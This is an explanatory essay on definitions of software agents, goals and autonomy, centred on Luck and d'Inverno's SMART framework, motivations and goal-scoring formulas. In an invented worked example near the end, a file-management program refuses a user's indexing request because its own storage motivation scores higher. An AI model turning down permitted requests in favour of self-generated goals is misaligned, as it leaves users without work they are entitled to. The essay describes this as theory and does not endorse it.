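# Autonomous software agents: whose goals they pursue, and when they stop being agents

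## What "agent", "goal" and "autonomy" mean in AI

In artificial intelligence (AI), an agent is, roughly, a system that acts in some environment, usually in pursuit of a goal. A software agent is a program whose environment may be a file system, an email account or the internet, and whose actions are commands. The term covers small utilities that sort a user's mail and, now, language models that browse the web and write and run code on someone's behalf. When researchers call such a program autonomous, they usually mean at least that no person directs each of its steps, though some mean much more.

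The words "agent", "goal" and "autonomy" came into heavy use before anyone had agreed on what they meant. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in their survey *Intelligent agents*, observe that AI can be defined as the attempt to build agents, yet mainstream AI researchers gave agents little thought until interest surged in the mid to late 1980s. They repeat the computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses people who build agents just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses AI researchers. Wooldridge and Jennings were not alarmed by this, since people can build useful things without agreeing on terms, but they worried that "agent" would become meaningless. Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, were more concerned. In a single recent collection of papers, they had found one author using "agent" for a persistent program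 with a specific purpose, another for a program that does something a person could do for you, and a third for an integrated reasoning process.

The choice of definition matters because some definitions allow a program to have goals of its own, while under others its goals always belong to somebody else.

### Two senses of an ordinary word

The English word "agent" comes from the Latin *agere*, "to drive, act, do". Merriam-Webster's definitions include something that produces an effect, such as a cleansing agent, and a person who acts or does business for someone else, such as an estate agent. Luck and d'Inverno complain that an earlier paper by Wooldridge and Jennings quoted the Concise Oxford Dictionary for the first sense and left out the second. They hold that acting for someone or something is what defines an agent. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996)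 compared ten definitions and concluded that they all seem to derive from one or both of these senses. They treated acting itself as the basic notion, because anyone who acts in place of another also acts.

*Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge's chapter in a textbook on multi-agent systems, uses the small program xbiff as an example. Xbiff runs on Unix computers with the X Windows display system. It keeps checking a user's incoming email and changes an icon on the screen when there are unread messages. It fits one sense of "agent" because it produces an effect, and the other because it does a chore for the user.

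Suppose the user leaves the company and nobody switches off the machine. Mail still arrives and xbiff's icon still changes. If an agent is simply something that acts, xbiff's status is the same as before. But if an agent has to act for someone else, it is no longer obvious that xbiff is one, because the person it was acting for has gone.

### Three definitions from the mid-1990s

The broadest of the well-known definitions comes from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook that 200 colleges and universities used in 1995, according to Franklin and Graesser. Its chapter *Intelligent Agents* (Russell and Norvig, 1995) defines an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on that environment through effectors. Effectors are the parts that carry out actions, such as a person's hands or a robot's motors. A software agent's inputs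 and outputs are strings of bits.

This definition excludes almost nothing. The square-root function on a calculator is an agent because it perceives keystrokes and acts by displaying a number. A clock is also an agent, though Russell and Norvig call it a degenerate one because it perceives nothing. Xbiff qualifies, as does a payroll program, which Franklin and Graesser test against several of the definitions. They point out that if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, then every program is an agent, and the word no longer distinguishes one program from another.

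Russell and Norvig offer the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems and deny that it divides the world into agents and everything else. They focus on how well an agent does, as judged by a performance measure that an outside observer sets, such as the amount of dirt a vacuum-cleaning agent picks up in an eight-hour shift. Another textbook, the second edition of *Artificial Intelligence* from Cambridge University Press, uses the term just as broadly and counts worms, thermostats, companies and countries as agents.

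Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a stricter definition in *Artificial life meets entertainment* (1995). She describes autonomous agents as computational systems that live in a complex, changing environment, where they sense and act autonomously and in this way achieve the goals or tasks "for which they are designed". The word "computational" excludes worms, people and mechanical clocks. Requiring a complex, changing environment presumably excludes the calculator. Xbiff qualifies if a mailbox is complex enough, but Franklin and Graesser could not tell whether the payroll program does.

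The last few words of Maes's definition matter most here, because they make the designer the one who sets the goals. Pursuing an end that its designer never had in mind would not help a program qualify as an agent in this sense. A year earlier, in *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents*, Maes (1994) wrote only that autonomous agents "try to satisfy a set of time-dependent goals or motivations", which leaves open where the goals come from.

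Wooldridge and Jennings instead list four properties. In what they call the weak notion of agency, an agent is a computer system, usually software, that has all four. It is autonomous, operating without the direct intervention of humans or others and with some control over its actions and internal state. It has social ability, interacting with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of agent-communication language. It is reactive, perceiving its environment and responding to changes in good time. It is also pro-active, taking the initiative in pursuit of a goal as well as responding to events.

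The calculator fails this test because it waits for someone to press a key, and the clock fails because it perceives nothing. Xbiff checks the mail unprompted, but changing an icon is hardly a language, so it probably fails on social ability. The list doesn't specify how much of each property is enough, so it can't settle the case Franklin and Graesser raise of a payroll program with a graphical interface and "a decidedly primitive communication language".

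Wooldridge and Jennings report that many AI researchers wanted a stronger notion of an agent. For these researchers, an agent's builders must also conceive or implement it using concepts usually applied to people, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation.

Wooldridge's textbook chapter draws the boundary differently again. It defines an agent as a computer system in some environment that is capable of autonomous action in order to meet its design objectives, and an *intelligent* agent as one that also has reactivity, pro-activeness and social ability. Under this definition, xbiff and the thermostat do count as agents, though not intelligent ones. Like the end of Maes's definition, the phrase "design objectives" makes the agent's purpose depend on whoever designed it.

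### What "autonomous" adds

Wooldridge and Jennings call a system autonomous if it runs without intervention and has some control over itself. Russell and Norvig use a stricter definition, under which a system is autonomous to the extent that its own experience, rather than knowledge its builder put in, determines its behaviour.

Russell and Norvig illustrate this with the clock. Suppose the manufacturer knew that the owner would fly from California to Australia on a certain date, and built in a mechanism to move the hands by six hours at the right moment. The clock would show the right time without anyone intervening, but they write that the intelligence seems to belong to the designer. Similarly, a program that plays chess by looking up every move in a table prepared beforehand would have no autonomy, however well it played. In a footnote, they concede that people also call a machine such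 as a driverless vehicle "autonomous" when nobody is directly controlling it, but say that they intend the stronger sense.

Neither sense depends on where the goals come from. A taxi-driving program might learn everything it knows about traffic from experience and still go wherever the passenger tells it. This program is autonomous by Russell and Norvig's standard. Luck and d'Inverno, who sort entities into objects, agents and autonomous agents, call an agent autonomous only if it generates its own goals, so the program would not qualify unless it also generated some goals itself.

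### Goals, subgoals and intentions

Luck and d'Inverno define a goal as a state of affairs to be achieved in the environment. Formally, it is a set of attributes, where an attribute is any perceivable feature of the world. The taxi's goal of being at the passenger's destination fits this definition because it describes how the world should be, and an observer could check whether the world is that way yet. Russell and Norvig note that a goal only divides states of the world into those that satisfy it and those that don't. To trade speed against safety, an agent needs a utility function, which assigns each state a number according to how desirable it is.

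A subgoal is a goal that an agent pursues only as a means to another goal. If the taxi has to turn left at the next junction, it may first need to get into the left-hand lane. The passenger never mentioned lanes, and if the passenger names a different destination, the taxi may no longer need to be in that one. Luck and d'Inverno's own example is a robot on a car production line, which gets tyres onto cars through a series of subgoals. A program pursuing a single goal that a person gave it can therefore come up with any number of subgoals that no person specified, so an action that nobody explicitly asked for may still serve the person's goal.

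Russell and Norvig say that an agent's goals need not be represented inside it, and may simply describe the standard by which people judge its design. Wooldridge makes a similar point about ordinary code. Someone who writes a procedure in Pascal or C intends it to have a certain effect, and that effect is the procedure's goal, whether or not any line of the code represents it.

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model makes objectives part of a system's design. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) explains the model using an air-traffic management system then on trial at Sydney airport. The system's beliefs are its information about the likely state of the world, such as the wind. Its desires are its objectives and their priorities, such as landing one aircraft at 19:00 and another at 19:01, and getting as many aircraft as possible through the runway. In the paper's terms, desires differ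 from goals because a system may have many desires at once and they may conflict. The system's intentions are the course of action it has currently chosen. It needs intentions because the wind may change while it is calculating or while the aircraft are on their way. Reconsidering everything at every step would take too long, and following the plan blindly might mean missing the objective, so the system commits to a plan and reconsiders only when something significant changes.

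In this model, a system's desires need not originate within it. Rao and Georgeff describe them as objectives "that the system is asked to accomplish", so the airport's system would have desires in their sense even if the airport supplied all of them.

### "Object", and three open questions

The word "object" can also mislead, especially readers who program. In object-oriented programming, an object is a piece of software that holds data, offers operations on those data (its methods) and exchanges messages with other objects. Wooldridge contrasts agents with these objects: an object can control its data, but once its programmer has made a method public, other objects can call that method at any time, so the object does not control its own behaviour. Luck and d'Inverno use "object" for anything that has attributes and is capable of actions, including a coffee cup, so every agent is also an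 object. From here on, "object" has Luck and d'Inverno's meaning.

With the vocabulary in place, the disagreements come down to three questions.

An agent may be anything that an observer can view as sensing and acting, or it may need certain abilities, or it may need to serve somebody's purpose. The last definition could include very simple things and exclude very sophisticated ones.

In most of the definitions above, designers, users or outside judges supply the agent's goals. It is not clear what would make a goal the agent's own. The answer could depend on where the goal came from, who can change it, whether the agent in some sense endorses it, or whose ends it serves.

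Accounts differ on when something stops being an agent. Luck and d'Inverno hold that an agent can revert to being a mere object once it serves no purpose, so Xbiff could stop being an agent if it kept changing its icon in an empty office. Franklin and Graesser define an autonomous agent by its sensing and acting over time in pursuit of its own agenda. They do not require that anyone use its output, so under their definition the user's departure would not determine whether Xbiff is still an agent.

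## An agent as anything that serves a goal

Many accounts of agency list properties, such as reactivity or social ability, and count a program as an agent if it has enough of them. Luck and d'Inverno, in *A Conceptual Framework for Agent Definition and Development*, argue that such lists describe agents without defining what an agent is. Their example is mobility, the ability to move from one host machine to another. Some researchers had treated it as a property of agents in general, but it identifies only one kind of agent and doesn't explain what all the kinds have in common. Luck and d'Inverno propose a minimal definition, in which an agent is anything that serves a goal. Some agents also have perception, memory, planning or communication, but none of these is required.

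The definition is part of SMART (Structured and Modular Agents and Relationship Types), a framework they developed over several papers. They wrote it in Z, a language based on set theory and logic that software engineers use to specify programs. They wanted definitions that were precise but close enough to code for people to build systems from them.

### Four levels

The framework starts with attributes and actions. A tree's being green is an attribute, and so is its being in a park. Nobody has to perceive an attribute, as long as an all-seeing observer could. An action is a discrete event that can change the environment by adding or removing attributes. When a factory robot moves from a car's first wheel to its second, it removes the attribute of being at the first wheel and adds that of being at the second.

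Later versions put a more basic level, the entity, underneath the three levels of the 1995 paper. In slightly simplified notation, the four definitions are:

- Entity: attributes ≠ ∅
- Object: an entity with capabilities ≠ ∅
- Agent: an object with goals ≠ ∅
- Autonomous agent: an agent with motivations ≠ ∅

Here "attributes" stands for the set of features a thing has, and "capabilities" for the set of actions it can perform. "Goals" and "motivations" are likewise sets. The symbol ∅ is the empty set, which has no members, so "goals ≠ ∅" means that there is at least one goal. Each definition adds a condition to the one before, which gives

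autonomous agents ⊆ agents ⊆ objects ⊆ entities,

where ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second.

A motivation can lead to a goal, but unlike a goal, it isn't a set of attributes. Luck and d'Inverno's example is greed, which describes no particular state of the world but might lead someone to form the goal of robbing a bank. The formal framework takes motivations as given, without specifying what they consist of or how they produce goals.

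In *Engagement and Cooperation in Motivated Agent Modelling*, Luck and d'Inverno (1996) add names for the things excluded at each stage. A neutral object has neither goals nor motivations, while a server agent has goals but no motivations.

These definitions leave a small gap. An object with motivations but no current goal, such as an idle robot, is neither an agent nor a neutral object, because agents must have goals and neutral objects can't have motivations. Luck and d'Inverno noticed the problem of idle autonomous agents and suggested in a footnote that such a robot would need a "null goal" to remain an agent.

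They use a teacup and a factory robot to show what goes into each set:

| Set | Teacup | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | stable, hard | red, large, heavy |
| Capabilities | support, store | lift, carry, hold |
| Goals | store tea | fix tyres, charge |
| Motivations | none | achievement, hunger |

The levels also differ in what determines a thing's next action. An object's next action depends only on its environment. An agent's also depends on its goals and what it perceives, and an autonomous agent's depends on its motivations as well. An action has the same effect on the world at every level, so a falling cup breaks the same way whether or not anyone was using it.

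### The cup, the robot, the rock and the program

A coffee cup that serves nobody's purpose is only an object. If a person fills it with coffee, it becomes that person's agent for storing coffee. If someone puts it on a stack of papers as a paperweight, it is an agent again. Luck and d'Inverno treat these as separate agents that arise from the same object at different times.

Luck and d'Inverno then imagine a half-full cup of lemon tea on a café table. A waiter who thinks the customer is still drinking from it sees an agent and leaves it alone, while one who thinks the tea isn't the customer's sees an object and may clear it away. It fits their definition better to say that the customer's purpose makes the cup an agent and that a waiter can be wrong about this. Luck and d'Inverno do describe these as different views of the cup, which could suggest that whether it is an agent depends on who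 is looking, but they also write that not everyone will know the cup is an agent, which implies that there is something to know.

The robot goes through all the levels above entity. Without a power supply, it can do little more than hold things up or weigh them down, much like the cup. With power but no goal, it can only move its arms at random and is still an object. It becomes an agent when it has a goal, such as riveting a panel onto a hull. The goal can be implicit in the robot's design, as in Russell and Norvig's account. Even random movements can make the robot an agent if they serve someone's goal of being entertained.

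Luck and d'Inverno make the robot autonomous by giving it motivations: achievement (getting its factory work done), hunger (its power level), and self-preservation (avoiding breakdowns). The robot can then stop work to recharge without anyone telling it to. They count the recharging goal as the robot's own because the robot generated it, though a critic might reply that an engineer chose the motivations.

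In a 1991 article on autonomous systems, Covrigaru and Lindsay argued that a rock isn't autonomous, since it isn't goal-directed. Luck and d'Inverno's framework gives the same answer, since a rock has no motivations. But Luck and d'Inverno say the rock is an agent if a camper uses it to hammer in tent pegs. They criticize Covrigaru and Lindsay for considering only whether the rock was autonomous and missing the possibility that it could be an agent without being autonomous.

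The last example is a programmer and a program. Programmers design programs to satisfy goals, but the goals are rarely explicit, and a program usually can't change them without its programmer. The program has no motivations, so it is a server agent. The programmer balances time and effort against cost, simplicity, ease of use and other considerations, and these motivations shape the program. She can change the program's goals by changing its code, and she can also change her own, so she is an autonomous agent.

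Luck and d'Inverno extend this to software agents that help users by adopting their goals. They say that whether such an agent is autonomous depends on whether it can function independently of its users and modify its goals to suit the circumstances. The independence condition doesn't match the formal definition, which mentions only motivations. A program that ran unattended for months on a goal its user had typed in would be functioning independently, but it would still be a server agent, like the taxi that goes wherever its passenger says.

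### Serving a goal and having one

Luck and d'Inverno write that an agent "has, or is ascribed" its goals. A cup merely satisfies a goal that belongs to the person using it, and they admit that saying the cup has "adopted" the goal is anthropomorphising. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe treat a knife the same way in *Autonomy*. When someone uses a knife to cut a steak, the knife may not possess that goal, but an observer can ascribe it to the knife.

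The notation doesn't preserve this distinction. The cup's set of goals contains "store tea" and the robot's contains "fix tyres", so both sets are non-empty. The definition of an agent treats the two alike, even though the robot might store its goal in memory and consult it before every movement, while the cup does neither.

One way to restore the difference between the robot and the cup is to imagine each without its goal. Luck and d'Inverno say that a robot with no goal could only move at random. The cup would still hold tea as before. Luck and d'Inverno concede something close to this when they write that goals give an agent without perception no extra functionality, although an observer can still model its behaviour as if goals influenced it.

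A goal can be related to a thing in at least three ways. The thing may be useful for the goal, as the cup is. The goal may shape what the thing does, as with the riveting robot and most working programs. Or the thing may have generated the goal. Luck and d'Inverno's levels separate useful things from idle ones, and things that generate goals from things that don't, but they don't separate the cup from the riveting robot. Someone who wonders whether a mail program really has a goal is probably asking about that difference.

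### The regress argument

If a cup is an agent because it serves a person's goal, then the person must already have had the goal. Luck and d'Inverno use this to argue that there must be autonomous agents. They give the argument in a few sentences, but it helps to separate the steps:

1. An agent that is not autonomous gets its goals from another agent.
2. The other agent either generated those goals or got them from a further agent.
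3. This can't go back for ever.
4. So some agent must generate goals.
5. An agent generates goals from motivations, which are non-derivative, meaning that they don't come from any higher goal or motivation.
6. So some agent must have motivations, and this agent is autonomous.

*Engagement and Cooperation* turns the idea into a formal definition of a chain of use. Suppose that a person uses a computer terminal to run a program, which accesses a database to find a library book. The chain runs from the person to the terminal, then to the program, then to the database, and all four share the goal of finding the book. Luck and d'Inverno require such a chain to start with an autonomous agent that generated the goal and to contain at least one agent after that. They also require that

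#(ran chain) = #chain.

Here "chain" is the list of agents that come after the autonomous one, "ran chain" is the set of agents in that list, and # counts members. If the list has three places and three different agents fill them, both sides of the equation equal 3. If the same agent appeared twice, the left side would be smaller, so the equation rules out repeats. Lists of this type in Z are finite by definition, so a chain must also end.

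None of this is evidence for step 3. The definition excludes endless and circular chains and puts an autonomous agent at the start of every chain that remains, but it doesn't explain why goals couldn't go round in a circle. Still, step 3 seems safe enough in practice. If two programs keep passing the same task back and forth, we can reasonably suppose that the task came from somewhere.

Step 5 is the weak one. Suppose evolution had produced a simple organism whose one fixed goal was to keep its body at a certain temperature, and which pursued everything else as a means to that. Its goal would be a state of affairs that an observer could check with a thermometer. The organism wouldn't have got this goal from another agent or generated it from a motivation. The chain would stop at this goal just as well as it stops at greed.

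Luck and d'Inverno might reply that the organism's attachment to that temperature is a motivation. But in a footnote to *A Conceptual Framework*, they accept that the line between goals and motivations depends on how someone models the environment. "Having more money than anyone else" is a goal if the model can represent it as an attribute, and otherwise it is a motivation. They keep motivations anyway because putting so much detail into the attributes would be unnatural, and because leaving motivations out would hide an important conceptual distinction and leave the chain of goal adoption without a starting point.

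The first two reasons are plausible, but the third doesn't seem right. The starting point has to be non-derivative to stop the regress, but a goal could be non-derivative too. Luck and colleagues report that Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher whose work they draw on, moved towards this distinction. He had earlier distinguished motivators from goals, but came to distinguish derivative from non-derivative "motivators or goals".

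The regress argument therefore supports only the claim that a chain of adopted goals has to start with something that no other agent supplied. A motivation could be that starting point, and there may be other good reasons to build motivations into an agent. The factory robot, for instance, needs some way to decide when a low battery matters more than an unfinished car. But that reason comes from the need to choose between goals, not from the regress.

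The argument also doesn't show that any machine is autonomous, since it would hold even if every chain started with a human being. Most of Luck and d'Inverno's chains do start with a person (the café customer, the library user or the programmer). The factory robot is the exception, and it is autonomous because they stipulate that it has motivations.

### Why autonomy is all or nothing

Covrigaru and Lindsay held that a system can be autonomous to some degree, depending on factors such as its complexity, its robustness, and the number and type of its goals. Luck and d'Inverno reject this, holding that autonomy is absolute and does not vary with context: "It either exists or it does not." This follows from their definition, since a set of motivations is either empty or it isn't.

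*Autonomy* offers more of a rationale. Luck and colleagues trace the word to the Greek for self-law or self-government and take it to mean the ability to make one's own rules for living or, in their terms, one's own goals. Depending on others to achieve a goal doesn't affect who generated it. In one of their examples, a researcher, Michael, can't finish a paper without collaborators, a laptop and a floppy disk to carry the draft home, but writing the paper is still his goal.

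In *Engagement and Cooperation*, Luck and d'Inverno discuss a scheme that counts an agent as autonomous for a given goal if it has all the actions and resources that some plan for achieving the goal requires. They object that a pocket calculator has everything it needs to add some numbers, yet they think it is obviously not autonomous. This is a fair objection to treating self-sufficiency as the whole of autonomy, though people who measure autonomy by degrees of independence may mean something else by the word.

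A yes-or-no answer is also useful in practice. A person can simply use a computer terminal, which Luck and d'Inverno call engaging it. They call getting help from a secretary cooperation, because the secretary can stop helping at any point. Anyone who wants help needs to know which situation they are in. An autonomous helper will adopt a goal only if doing so serves its own motivations, so they will have to persuade it.

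Luck and colleagues write that one can either generate one's own goals or one can't, adding in brackets that they are "ignoring possibilities of degrees of goal generation, of course". Ignoring degrees leaves out quite a lot. Suppose an office program takes a thousand goals a month from its users and generates one from a motivation to keep its disk tidy. By the formal definition, it is autonomous in exactly the same sense as its users. One could reasonably ask what share of its goals it generates, or how much those goals affect what it does, and both are matters of degree. The all-or-nothing view is best read as addressing only whether the program generates any goals at all.

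### Whether the definition is too wide

The obvious objection is that a definition of "agent" that includes cups, knives and rocks is too wide to be useful. People who build agents want a word for systems that do something other software doesn't. Wooldridge had already worried that the word would lose its meaning, and argued in 1997 that only systems that merit the label should have it. Luck and d'Inverno cite this argument with approval in the same paper where they count the teacup as an agent, though they admit that the cup is a counter-intuitive example and that it is much more natural to talk about robots.

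Luck and d'Inverno's definition is narrower than it first looks, because it excludes anything that nobody is using and that isn't pursuing a goal of its own. They would class a calculator left in a drawer as an object, while Russell and Norvig would still class it as an agent. In other respects Luck and d'Inverno's definition is wider than Russell and Norvig's, since it doesn't require an agent to sense anything.

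Luck and d'Inverno's main reply is that it is useful to know who is using what. In their example, a colleague is writing with a pencil, which makes it her agent, so anyone who wants to borrow it has to negotiate with her. It also helps to know why she is using it, because she will probably refuse if she has an important deadline and may well agree if her reason for writing is weak. They point out that the relationships would be exactly the same if the pencil were a robot. If two robots are moving a crate of books and only one of them is autonomous, it may be sensible to infer that the autonomous one is using the other. Someone who wants help from either robot should then negotiate with the autonomous one.

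In cases like these, an object's intelligence doesn't matter. A sophisticated robot and a pencil pose the same problem if someone else is already using them. Luck and colleagues say they base their distinctions on function and purpose to avoid separating knives from robots arbitrarily when that isn't useful. d'Inverno and Luck (2012), in *Creativity through Autonomy and Interaction*, defend the café example on the same grounds. A cup isn't computational, but a waiter who understands its relationship to the drinker knows not to take it away.

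This is a good argument for keeping track of who is using what, but a weaker one for using the word "agent". The waiter only needs to know that the cup is in use, and the person who wants to borrow the pencil only needs to know the same about the pencil. The comparison also holds only for certain questions. Predicting what a thing will do when circumstances change requires treating a pencil and a robot very differently, since the robot may detect the change and alter its plan.

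Luck and d'Inverno answer this second point by saying that people can add whatever distinctions they need. In *A Conceptual Framework*, they define narrower classes of agents, such as those with memory, those with plans and those that keep models of other agents. They also relate the four properties on Wooldridge and Jennings's list to the framework. Autonomy has its own level, pro-activeness goes mainly with agents that plan, and social ability is not required. They assign reactivity to every agent, arguing that an agent's actions always depend on its environment. This doesn't quite fit the cup, because reactivity includes perceiving the environment, and they say elsewhere that a cup perceives nothing.

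Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *Structuring a Z Specification to Provide a Formal Framework for Autonomous Agent*, deliberately keep the definition broad so that it covers hardware and software, "intelligent and unintelligent", without requiring a particular internal design. They aim to specify how control over a thing is directed and leave its workings to the designer. As a result, someone who learns that a program is an agent in this sense knows almost nothing about what it can do. They know only that it is serving a goal, and still have to find out whose goal it is.

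## How goals are generated and adopted

To find out whose goal a program is serving, we need to know how the program came to have it. In Luck and d'Inverno's framework, an agent either generates a goal from its own motivations, which only autonomous agents can do, or adopts a goal that another agent already has. *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) sketches both processes. *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1998) gives the fullest account and also describes how an agent gets rid of goals.

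### What a motivation consists of

Luck and d'Inverno define a motivation as any desire or preference that can lead an agent to generate or adopt goals, and that affects how its attempts to satisfy them turn out. They adapted this from the psychologist Ziva Kunda. In their simplest representation, a motivation is a triple,

⟨m, v, b⟩,

where m is the kind of motivation, v is a real number giving its strength, and b is True if the strength is fixed and False if it can vary. A delivery robot might have the triples ⟨hunger, 3, False⟩ and ⟨safety, 8, True⟩. As the battery runs down, the 3 rises, and after the robot recharges it falls again. The 8 never changes.

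Luck and d'Inverno give each agent a fixed set of motivations, which they regard as innate, so a robot without curiosity will never acquire it. The strength of each motivation can vary, which is why an agent doesn't always respond to the same situation in the same way. For example, a robot may pass a charging point in the morning but stop at it in the afternoon.

An agent also needs a rule for turning the strengths of its motivations into behaviour. Luck and d'Inverno mention two possible rules but don't commit to either. In one, a motivation must exceed a threshold before the agent acts on it. In the other, the strongest motivation takes control. The triple is optional, since the formal specification doesn't depend on the internal structure of motivations and would work equally well with a more elaborate representation.

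### Reasons, goals and subgoals

In Luck and d'Inverno's bank robbery example, greed gives someone a reason to rob a bank, while the goal specifies what to do. The robber achieves the goal once he has the money, but he may still be as greedy as before, and his greed might next lead him to a different bank or to fraud. Greed isn't enough by itself, though. Luck and d'Inverno say that it may lead to the robbery "if other motivations permit", and a strong enough fear of prison would presumably prevent it.

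They also hold that different motivations can lead to different results even when the goals are the same. Suppose one robber is greedy and another needs money for his daughter's operation. Both have the goal of robbing the bank, but the father might leave once he has enough, while the greedy robber might empty the vault. An observer who knew only their goals wouldn't predict this difference.

Much of this goes back to Aaron Sloman's work on motives. In *Why robots will have emotions* (1981), Sloman and Croucher argued that to understand emotions we need to understand motives and the processes they can produce. As Luck and d'Inverno describe the paper, a motive is a representation that plays a part in deciding what to do, such as a desire, a taste or an ideal. Some motives specify goals directly, and others generate new motives or settle conflicts between existing ones. Sloman contrasts these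 with "mere subgoals", which matter only because of what they lead to.

He adds that sometimes "a mere subgoal comes to be valued as an end", because the information about why it was adopted has been lost. Someone may start saving money to buy a house and still be saving thirty years later, when the house no longer interests them. A new acquaintance could not tell that the saving had ever been a means to something else.

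Luck and d'Inverno's model doesn't easily accommodate this change. The agent's set of goals lists states of affairs without recording why the agent wants them, so the information Sloman has in mind is missing from the start. But the agent also assesses its goals against its motivations. A goal that no longer served any motivation could remain for a while, but the agent would have reason to drop it as soon as it became burdensome. The goal couldn't become a motivation, because the range of motivations is fixed. A program that came to value a former subgoal for its own sake would need a design in which that range could change.

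Beaudoin and Sloman (1991), in *A proposal for a study of motive processing*, point out that people have many independent motivators, so one top-level goal cannot explain all their behaviour. People also have limited resources for dealing with their motives. An artificial agent with several motivations and limited resources likewise needs a way to choose between the goals that its motivations favour, and Luck and d'Inverno's solution is to score the goals.

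### Scoring sets of goals

Each autonomous agent has a store of known goals, which Luck and d'Inverno call its goalbase. An agent can know a goal without having it, just as someone can own a recipe without planning to cook it. To generate a goal, the agent takes it from the store and adds it to the goals it currently has.

The agent decides which goals to take by comparing their effects on its motivations. In simplified notation, it calculates

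effect(M, G, N),

where M is its set of motivations, G is the set of goals that it already has, and N is a set of goals that it might add. The result is a whole number, and higher is better. The agent picks a set N from the store such that

effect(M, G, N) ≥ effect(M, G, N′)

for every set N′ of goals in the store. Its goals then become G ∪ N, which means everything that is in either set.

The calculation includes the current goals because the value of a new goal depends on what the agent is already doing. The agent shouldn't generate a goal it already has or one that is incompatible with its other goals. It scores whole sets of new goals because two goals may help or interfere with each other. The candidates include the empty set, so the agent can add nothing if every new goal would make matters worse.

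Agents drop goals in much the same way. A second function scores the effect of removing a set of current goals, and the agent removes the set with the highest score. Luck and d'Inverno say that an agent should add the best new goals unless dropping some old ones would do more for its motivations. A generated goal lasts until the agent that generated it drops it, even if the agent has already achieved it, because the specification has no rule that removes a goal as soon as it is achieved.

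The papers don't include a method for calculating an effect, so anyone who wants a numerical example has to supply the arithmetic. In their 1995 sketch, Luck and d'Inverno acknowledge that they haven't specified how motivations change in response to the environment or how agents negotiate.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Imagine a program that looks after a company's shared files. It pursues one goal at a time and has three motivations:

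- ⟨free storage, 6, False⟩
- ⟨save power, 2, True⟩
- ⟨helpfulness, 5, True⟩

The program's store contains three goals: archive old files, put the machine to sleep, and make a searchable index of a folder. A user has just requested the index. Suppose that achieving each goal would advance or set back each motivation by a certain amount. To score a goal, the program multiplies each gain or loss by the strength of the motivation and adds up the results. This weighting is invented for illustration and isn't Luck and d'Inverno's.

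| Goal | Change in free storage | Change in power saving | Change in helpfulness | Score at first | Score after archiving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive old files | +0.8 | −0.5 | 0 | 3.8 | −0.2 |
| Sleep | 0 | +1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Index the folder | +0.1 | −0.5 | +0.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

At first, archiving scores (6 × 0.8) + (2 × −0.5) = 3.8, and indexing scores (6 × 0.1) + (2 × −0.5) + (5 × 0.6) = 2.6. The program generates the goal of archiving and refuses the user's request, even though indexing would do some good and is better than going to sleep.

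Once the program has archived the old files, the disk has plenty of room, and the strength of the storage motivation falls from 6 to 1. Archiving now scores (1 × 0.8) + (2 × −0.5) = −0.2. If dropping a goal scores the opposite of pursuing it, dropping the archiving goal now scores 0.2, up from −3.8, so the program drops it. Sleeping still scores 2, and indexing scores 0.1 − 1 + 3 = 2.1, so the program adopts the request. Only the strength of the program's storage motivation has changed, and the user hasn't offered or explained anything.

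(Luck and d'Inverno's functions return whole numbers. Multiplying every score by ten would satisfy this requirement without changing the order.)

The result is sensitive to the strengths, so whoever sets the strength of helpfulness largely decides how obliging the program is. If helpfulness were 4.8 instead of 5, indexing would score 1.98 after the archiving, and the program would go to sleep. If helpfulness were 8, indexing would score 4.4 at the start, and the program would do it first.

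The outcome also depends on limiting the program to one goal at a time, whereas Luck and d'Inverno let agents have several. If the program could archive and index together, and the effects added up, the pair would score 6.4 and the program would accept the request immediately.

### Ascription, sharing and voluntary adoption

The file program could refuse the request because it had motivations of its own. Most things people use can't refuse anything. Luck and d'Inverno describe a different kind of goal adoption for each level of their framework, with examples involving two people, Anne and Bill, who share an office.

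The simplest case is a neutral object, such as an unused cup in the office. When Anne pours her tea into it, the formal operation adds her goal of storing tea to the cup's empty set of goals and leaves its attributes and capabilities unchanged. This is adoption by ascription. Anne doesn't need to consult anyone first, because she isn't disrupting anyone else's use of the cup.

Suppose Anne is already using the cup as a paperweight, and Bill wants somewhere to put flowers. The cup can do both jobs, so Bill can add his goal to Anne's and they can share the cup. Sharing would work badly if Bill wanted to drink tea, because he would have to make and drink it without moving the cup. He might then ask Anne to release the cup, or displace her goal by taking it without asking, but either way it would stop being her paperweight.

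The formal rule for sharing requires only that the cup doesn't already have the new goals. Tea passes that test as easily as flowers. Luck and d'Inverno give a more useful condition in *Engagement and Cooperation*, which applies to Anne rather than to the cup. If A is her goal and B is Bill's, she will be disposed to share when

effect on Anne of {A, B} > effect on Anne of {A}.

Under this condition, Anne has to gain something from Bill having flowers, even if it is only the pleasure of obliging a colleague. It isn't enough that they do her no harm.

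Luck and d'Inverno call goal adoption voluntary for autonomous agents and obligatory for other agents. If Anne asks Bill, an autonomous agent, to help her move a heavy table, he may refuse. Formally, Bill adopts Anne's goal only if no other set of goals in his store would score higher. Anne might persuade him by convincing him that moving the table would do more for his own motivations than he had thought, which would raise the goal's score.

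The prose requires only "some motivational benefit" in helping, which is a lower standard than the formula's requirement that Bill has nothing better to do. At the start of the illustration, the file program refused to index even though it would have gained 2.6 from doing so. The formula makes more sense for an agent that can do only one thing at a time, because helping takes time it could spend on something else.

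Bill can still change his mind after agreeing to help Anne move the table. If Anne then ruins one of his own arrangements, for example by taking a cup he was using, he may drop the goal of moving the table, provided that dropping it is now the best option for his motivations. The table is just as heavy as before and Anne needs him just as much, but these facts affect his decision only if they affect his scores.

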